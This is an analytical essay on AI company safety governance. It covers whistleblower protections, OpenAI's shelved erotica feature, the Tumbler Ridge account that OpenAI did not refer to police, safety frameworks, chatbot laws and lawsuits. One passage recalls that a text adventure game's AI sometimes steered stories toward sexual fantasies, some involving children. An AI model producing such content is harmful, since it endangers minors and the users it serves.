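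The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by letting employees report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so emotional dependence could qualify if the evidence of harm were strong enough. But CEB (2026), which publishes guidance for California lawyers, described federal proposals as stalled in January 2026.

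In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The risks they listed included manipulation and misinformation, as well as loss of control. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts.

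### Going to a regulator or the press

A regulator has powers that the engineer lacks, such as demanding internal documents. But it has no duty to act on a tip, and an investigation can take years. New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and got its court order on chatbots in August 2026. A tip to a regulator is therefore unlikely to stop a launch, although the regulator may later force the company to change the product.

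Going to a journalist can work much faster. Meta removed its rules on romantic talk with children within weeks of a reporter's questions, although its own staff had earlier objected to related plans without success. But neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 lists journalists among the people an employee may tell. If the engineer gave a reporter confidential documents, the company could probably fire them for it, so this route carries the greatest personal risk.

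Former employees usually risk less by speaking out. But until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit agreements to take away shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

Former Meta employees have given some of the most detailed public testimony about harm to young people. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had returned to the company as a consultant, emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021 with evidence that many teenagers on Instagram received unwanted sexual advances. He told a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that Meta had failed to act on such warnings. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified that Meta had suppressed research on harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this and said that since 2022 it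 had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in that part of the business.

None of this testimony was about chatbots, and Meta saw the disputes differently from all three witnesses. But Béjar's case is similar to the engineer's. Béjar had data, seniority and direct access to the chief executive, and still needed a Senate hearing to get much public attention.

### The dispute over erotic content at OpenAI

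In October 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for adults who had verified their age. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* that Altman presented this as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". Altman also wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". The argument has some force, since erotica is legal and adults can easily find it elsewhere. Altman said, too, that OpenAI had reduced the serious mental health problems that had made it cautious.

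Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI, challenged that last claim in The New York Times two weeks later. He doubted that the mental health problems were fixed and asked OpenAI to publish evidence. He also recalled that in 2021 the company had discovered that a text adventure game was using its AI for sexual fantasies, some of them involving children. Users started many of these stories, but the AI sometimes steered the plot that way itself. OpenAI decided to prohibit erotica.

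The announcement had also surprised OpenAI's staff. It came hours after the company introduced a council of outside experts on well-being. When OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, the members unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. They argued that erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told them it would go ahead anyway.

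The age checks were a serious problem because OpenAI's system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would be 12 million young people. Many would never have asked for erotica, but even one in ten would be more than a million. OpenAI could have made the system stricter, but more adults would then have had to prove their age.

Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, also opposed the plan. She told colleagues that OpenAI's protections against child exploitation content were too weak and that the company couldn't adequately keep adult material from teenagers. OpenAI fired her in early January, after she took a leave of absence. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. Beiermeister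 called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised".

The timing looks suspicious, but no public evidence shows whether the company used the complaint as a pretext. The executive could have been right about the product and still have treated a colleague badly.

OpenAI postponed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), based on a Financial Times report, gives several reasons. Engineers struggled to train a model that would write erotica without producing illegal scenarios. Some employees couldn't see how the feature served the company's mission, and some investors thought it risked OpenAI's reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI said it would first do long-term research on sexual chats and emotional attachment.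 The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

A named category would have told OpenAI little it didn't already know. Beiermeister's team already had the mandate to write rules for the product, outside experts had given their opinion, and somebody had measured the error rate of the age checks. But OpenAI had no rule that made the launch depend on any of this. If it had promised not to release sexual content until its system misjudged fewer than, say, 1% of minors, the 12% result would have blocked the feature in January. Instead, the objections succeeded alongside technical problems and a weak business case. OpenAI might have launched the feature if the market for erotica had been larger.

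A category would have done less to protect Beiermeister. It might have given her a formal way to report that the company was about to break its own rule, and a dated record of her objection. That record could matter in California, where courts presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. But a report is protected only if it concerns a suspected violation of law. A warning about weak protections against child exploitation could qualify, but an objection to legal erotica for adults probably would not.

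### The account that OpenAI didn't report to the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then shot dead five students and an educational assistant at her former school. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence, and human reviewers had examined it. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the company's rule was to refer a user only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI concluded that the conversations didn't show credible or imminent planning.

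Accounts differ on who made that decision. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a group of staff who debated whether to alert police and decided against it. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. Both rely on the Wall Street Journal. In a lawsuit filed on 21 September 2026, British Columbia alleges that safety staff recommended calling the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province cites OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the same newspaper, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

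The province also claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack, Owen (2026) reported in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. It might have, depending on what officers would have done with a tip eight months in advance. Survivors and others have brought their own claims, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* puts the total at 37.

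OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referring accounts to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that an account can now meet the criteria even if the user never mentions the target, means or timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

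O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI had apparently begun loosening them before the shooting. If it had then rechecked the accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have found this one in time. The ban had also failed, because the shooter had opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name.

A lower threshold for calling the police also has drawbacks. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) for more openness about companies' practices rather than wider reporting to the police. Suppose reviewers examined 10,000 accounts a year for violent talk and ten of those users went on to attack someone. Referring every account would mean reporting 9,990 people who would never have attacked anyone. Some might be writing fiction, and others might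 stop telling anyone about their violent thoughts. OpenAI currently tries to limit unnecessary referrals by investigating only the more serious cases further before deciding whether to call the police, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

OpenAI's list of harms already covered this case. The company had a policy against violence, a detector that worked, trained reviewers and a written threshold for calling the police. Its safety framework governed decisions about releasing models, so another category there would not have applied. The threshold was too strict, and if the province's account is true, the employees who thought so had no way to make their leaders reconsider. OpenAI could have required a second opinion from someone outside the chain of command whenever reviewers wanted to call the police and a manager disagreed.

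Whistleblower law would not have helped those employees much either. Eight deaths fall below SB 53's threshold. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report violations of American law, and OpenAI's decision apparently broke none. An employee who called the Canadian police on their own would have been disclosing a user's private conversations without the company's permission. Eby wants Canada to set a national threshold for when AI companies must alert the authorities. That could require OpenAI to alert the police, but a California employee who reported the company for failing to do so would still have uncertain protection, because the law it broke would be Canadian.

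## Would wider frameworks work better than separate rules?

An employee can report a breach of a safety framework only if the framework covers the subject, so one remedy is to add categories such as mental health and child safety. A developer could instead keep the framework narrow and create a separate binding process for other harms. Most developers have done neither, and they have some good reasons.

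### The case for a short list

People take warnings under a safety framework seriously partly because they are rare. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 when it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in one model. Its executives might have acted more slowly if they had received a new warning every week through the same process.

Suppose each category has a test that wrongly fails 5% of sound models, and the errors are independent. About 14% of sound models would fail at least one test if there were three categories, and about 64% would if there were twenty. With twenty categories, executives would have to overrule a false alarm at most launches, and they might get so used to it that they also overruled a correct one.

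This is a good argument against letting every category stop a release in the same way, but a framework can attach different consequences to different findings. Google's framework already has alert thresholds that only trigger a closer look, and lower levels for some harms that are significant but not severe. A developer could list emotional dependence and require a written explanation for a poor score, while reserving an automatic halt for weapons.

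Supporters of a short list also argue that a safety team has limited time. This affects managers more than specialists. A virologist can't do much to improve a test for psychosis, so a company that added mental health to its framework would mostly need to hire other specialists. But they would compete with the virologist for computing power, executives' time and time in the last few days before a launch.

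Critics of the industry often make the opposite complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing.

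The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophes whatever they had read. In one experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms lower by 0.42 points out of ten, but this result was borderline statistically significant and didn't recur in the larger experiment that followed.

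*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary that discusses the experiments, argues that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. That may be right about public debate, but the experiments are very weak evidence about staffing. A survey respondent can worry about two dangers at once, but a manager with ten posts to fill can't give all ten to both. The participants also saw only a few headlines, while a company's priorities develop over years.

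OpenAI's remaining argument for a short list is that it can only set thresholds for risks it can measure. This has become less convincing since 2025, because OpenAI now scores its models on emotional reliance and mental health emergencies. Choosing a passing score is still hard, because clinicians disagree about a quarter of the answers. But OpenAI has accepted similar vagueness for biological weapons, a danger it considered serious enough to track without specifying how many novices a model must be able to help.

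### What a fixed list misses

People who want wider frameworks argue that a company neglects harms its framework doesn't list. A tracked category brings regular tests, a senior person in charge and a published rule, and work on a harm is easier to postpone without these. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute criticized an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and called the industry's focus "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)".

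A company's list can also miss harms that nobody has thought of yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether developers promise to look for such harms. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework received 0% on a criterion it didn't mention, 10% for barely acknowledging it and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

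The median framework scored 18% overall. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. A framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%, so developers could improve a good deal by adopting commitments their peers have already made.

The companies did much worse on unknown risks. To score well, a company had to commit to open-ended testing for new kinds of danger, by both its own staff and outsiders. Amazon received 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA received 7%, but all three had only hinted that their testing might turn up something new. The other nine, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, received 0%. (The paper's discussion section has eight zeros, but its detailed table has nine.)

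Developers also rarely explained why they left risks out. OpenAI scored 50% for justifying its exclusions, Anthropic and G42 each scored 25%, and no other developer scored above 10%. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but didn't explain which criteria the excluded risks failed.

Meta scored higher, at 50%, on a related criterion, looking for new risks after release, because it holds periodic exercises to imagine new threats. But Meta would add a new risk to its assessments only if a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, and many harms would be obvious long before that.

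These scores have several limitations:

- The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company that searches for new harms without promising to do so there would still get 0%.
- They scored whether a commitment was present, and couldn't tell whether the company kept it or did it well.
- SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score.
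- The search for unknown risks makes up only 5% of the overall score, so the ranking is a poor guide to who is best prepared for a surprise.

The criterion also concerns new kinds of catastrophe, so a company could earn full marks by looking for those and still have no plan for people becoming dependent on chatbots.

Adding categories for mental health and child safety would only partly solve the problem of fixed lists. If xAI had added both in early 2025, its framework would still have had no category for the sexualised images of adult women that Grok produced the following winter. If a company adds categories only after scandals, its framework won't cover new kinds of harm when they first appear.

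A more useful addition would be a duty to search for new kinds of harm. OpenAI once had a similar duty: as Stelling and colleagues point out, its 2023 framework included a "dedicated workstream" for finding new categories of risk, and described the existing list as "almost certainly not exhaustive". The 2025 version contains no such commitment. A company can't set a threshold for a danger nobody has imagined, but it can pay a few people to read users' complaints, talk to clinicians and teachers, and report what they find. Those people might well have noticed in 2024 that some users were treating ChatGPT as a therapist.

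### Do wider lists make companies safer?

Cohere and NVIDIA already have frameworks with wider lists of harms. According to METR's comparison of frameworks, Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination, while NVIDIA's covers persuasion and discrimination on a large scale. But in December 2025, neither framework contained capability thresholds or conditions for halting a deployment. Cohere had the lowest score in SaferAI's study despite having one of the widest lists.

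A framework can evidently include a category that has no power to block a release. The two companies are an imperfect test, though, because both sell mainly to other businesses and neither runs a chatbot that many teenagers use.

The Future of Life Institute's index allows a broader comparison because it grades safety frameworks and current harms separately. These are the grades from July 2026:

| Company | Safety framework | Current harms |
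|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

Anthropic got the best grade in both columns and Mistral failed both, so careful companies may tend to be careful about everything. But Z.ai and Alibaba did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, even though only Meta and xAI have safety frameworks. The reviewers marked Meta down for its record on children's safety and xAI for Grok's sexualised images, and neither company's framework covers those subjects.

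Differences between individual grades deserve little weight. Seven experts assigned the grades and could weigh the evidence as they liked. The "current harms" grade also covers privacy, watermarks, military work and results on standard safety tests. A company with hundreds of millions of users in the West probably attracts more lawsuits and investigative reporting than one whose users mostly live in China. The institute expects its method to understate the harm, partly because psychosis and self-harm are hard to compare across companies.

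With those reservations, the grades suggest that a decent framework doesn't prevent a poor record on the harms it leaves out. They can't show whether adding those harms to the framework would have improved the record.

### Why a separate process might work better

A framework like OpenAI's is badly designed for handling harm in ordinary conversation, even if the company adds the right category. It doesn't normally cover an update that makes the model flatter users, or a carelessly written system prompt. It is meant to assess whether a model could help cause a disaster, but the important question for emotional dependence is how often the model behaves badly. Its main remedy is to hold back the whole model, when keeping one feature from teenagers might be enough.

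A separate process could have rules that fit these harms:

| | Safety framework | Separate process for harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | A new or much more capable model | Any update, new feature or important change to the system prompt |
| What testers measure | The worst a model could help someone do | How often the model responds badly, and to whom |
| What failure leads to | No release until safeguards are adequate | A delay, a limited release or a change to one feature |
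| Whose judgement matters | Experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI research | Clinicians, child-safety specialists and experts on abuse |

This arrangement keeps the best feature of a short list, because an alarm about a biological weapon would not have to compete for attention with a slight fall in a mental-health score. It also addresses the complaint that unlisted work loses priority, if the separate process has real authority.

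That condition is hard to meet, because companies have tended to treat their other processes as less important. OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, but published no passing score for emotional reliance. Meta left child safety to its ordinary policy staff, who approved rules that allowed romantic talk with children. A company with two processes needs to publish a minimum standard for each and name the person who can hold a release. Superiors who overrule that person should have to give their reasons in writing.

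A separate process with those features would be better than adding categories to a framework, but a company could abandon it whenever it became expensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. If they can weaken or drop their most prominent safety commitments, they could do the same more quietly with a promise about dependence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

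Voluntary protections can be fragile, as Character.AI's bankruptcy shows. The company restricted what under-18s could do on its service in 2025, then went bankrupt. In October 2026, forty attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse those restrictions because no law required them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). They wanted any sale to include protections for children and for the private conversations the company had collected.

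### What do chatbot laws require?

Laws on companion chatbots are the closest external equivalent of the separate process. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) calls 2025 the first year in which several states, including Utah, New York, California and Maine, considered or passed bills specifically about chatbots. The New York and California laws require companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Utah's law covers chatbots that offer mental-health support.

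California's SB 243 is the most useful example because it contains something like a blocking rule. The bill, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), bars an operator from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the details.

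The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers, can meet a person's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts simple voice assistants, most video game characters and bots used only for customer service or office work. A general-purpose assistant with memory could easily fall within the definition. Because the definition doesn't depend on how advanced the underlying model is, the law can also cover small companion apps that have never had a safety framework.

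It requires a protocol but doesn't specify how well the protocol must work, so an operator could meet the requirement with a system that fails in long conversations, as ChatGPT's safeguards sometimes did.

The protections for children are also narrow. They apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, and they require it to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Much of the romantic talk that Meta's old rules allowed would probably have been legal.

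Legislators had considered a stronger bill. An earlier version required regular outside audits and a public summary of the results, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Another analysis from the California Legislature describes a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use. Pediatricians and Common Sense Media supported the bill, and an industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed it. The final law omits both the audits and the ban, which were the provisions most relevant to emotional dependence.

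From July 2027, operators will have to report every year how often they referred users to crisis services, and the state will publish the figures. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. Someone at each company will therefore be legally required to measure one of these harms, which no safety framework has required. The figures will be hard to interpret, since a rise could mean that more users are in trouble or that the company got better at noticing them.

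People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A company whose missing safeguards injured 50,000 people once each could owe at least $50 million. But each person would have to show that the violation caused a real injury, which would be difficult for someone who merely wasn't reminded to take a break.

SB 243 gives employees more to report under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, though it has no provisions about them. Suppose an engineer discovers that a chatbot stops recommending crisis lines after 200 messages. Since SB 243 took effect in 2026, the engineer may reasonably suspect that the company is breaking the law, and the company can't lawfully punish them for reporting it. SB 243 adds much less protection for an engineer worried about users becoming dependent on the chatbot, because it doesn't forbid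 companies from fostering dependence.

California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The new laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). A session limit addresses heavy use more directly than a reminder that a teenager can dismiss. Staff can also easily check before a launch whether the limit works.

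### Regulators and the courts

Regulators and courts can also deal with harms that no chatbot law mentions, because they rely on general duties that apply to almost any business.

| Source of pressure | The company's duty | Who enforces it | How it could help an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission inquiries | Answer questions and hand over documents | The commission | Managers need accurate answers about testing |
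| State consumer protection law | Avoid deceptive claims and unfair practices | Mainly attorneys general | A poor test result may contradict the advertising |
| Product liability | Design a reasonably safe product and warn of its dangers | Injured people and their families | A written warning may later become evidence |

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children. The companies included OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Google's parent company and Character.AI. The commission asked, among other things, how they tested for harm before and after release, approved chatbot characters and made money from users' attention. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

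An inquiry like this doesn't require a company to run any tests, but a company that hasn't run any has to either admit that to a federal agency or give a false answer. Staff who have been asking for a test of emotional dependence can point to the agency's question. An employee who sees a false answer could report it, since knowingly misleading a federal agency is a crime.

The FTC returned to the subject in October 2026, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. The agency requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials. Such demands could lead to a case against either company.

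State attorneys general have moved faster. Eight of them sued OpenAI that month, and *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* (Campbell, 2026) reported another suit in November. Most of the claims concern deception, but Arizona also argues that it was unfair to design a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing. If a court agreed, a company could break the law by failing to test for dependence, even if it had never promised parents anything. Employees are unprotected when a harmful product breaks no specific rule, and such a ruling would close much of that gap.

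The states want financial penalties and the deletion of some data. They also want court orders that could stop OpenAI from testing advanced AI until it has specific safeguards, which would be a stronger blocking power than any developer has given its own safety staff. As Bernard and Hendrix note, the complaints rely partly on warnings from whistleblowers and other insiders. The complaints also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, so even an old promise about staffing or resources can be used as evidence.

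OpenAI replied that its protections for young people were "industry-leading" and asked for policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company", as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports. The request is self-interested but reasonable, because a lawsuit binds only the company that loses it, and a rival with a worse chatbot can carry on until someone sues it too. The suits also combine claims about medical advice, privacy, hacking and suicide, so a settlement might produce a large payment but only vague duties on each issue.

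Under product liability law, a company can be responsible for an unsafe design or a missing warning even if its advertising was honest. Arkansas claimed defective design in its suit against OpenAI, and many of the families have too. Plaintiffs usually have to show that the design caused the injury, which is harder with a conversation than with a faulty brake. In many states, they also have to show that the company could have chosen a safer design at a reasonable cost.

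That last requirement gives an employee's written proposal some value. If an engineer suggests a safer version and managers reject it, a jury may read the exchange. Company lawyers know this, so they may urge managers to respond properly, but they may also urge engineers to put less in writing.

Meta's staff created this kind of record when they objected to romantic chatbots for teenagers. Their messages later surfaced in New Mexico's lawsuit and may have helped the state win its court order, but by then the chatbots had been available for more than two years.
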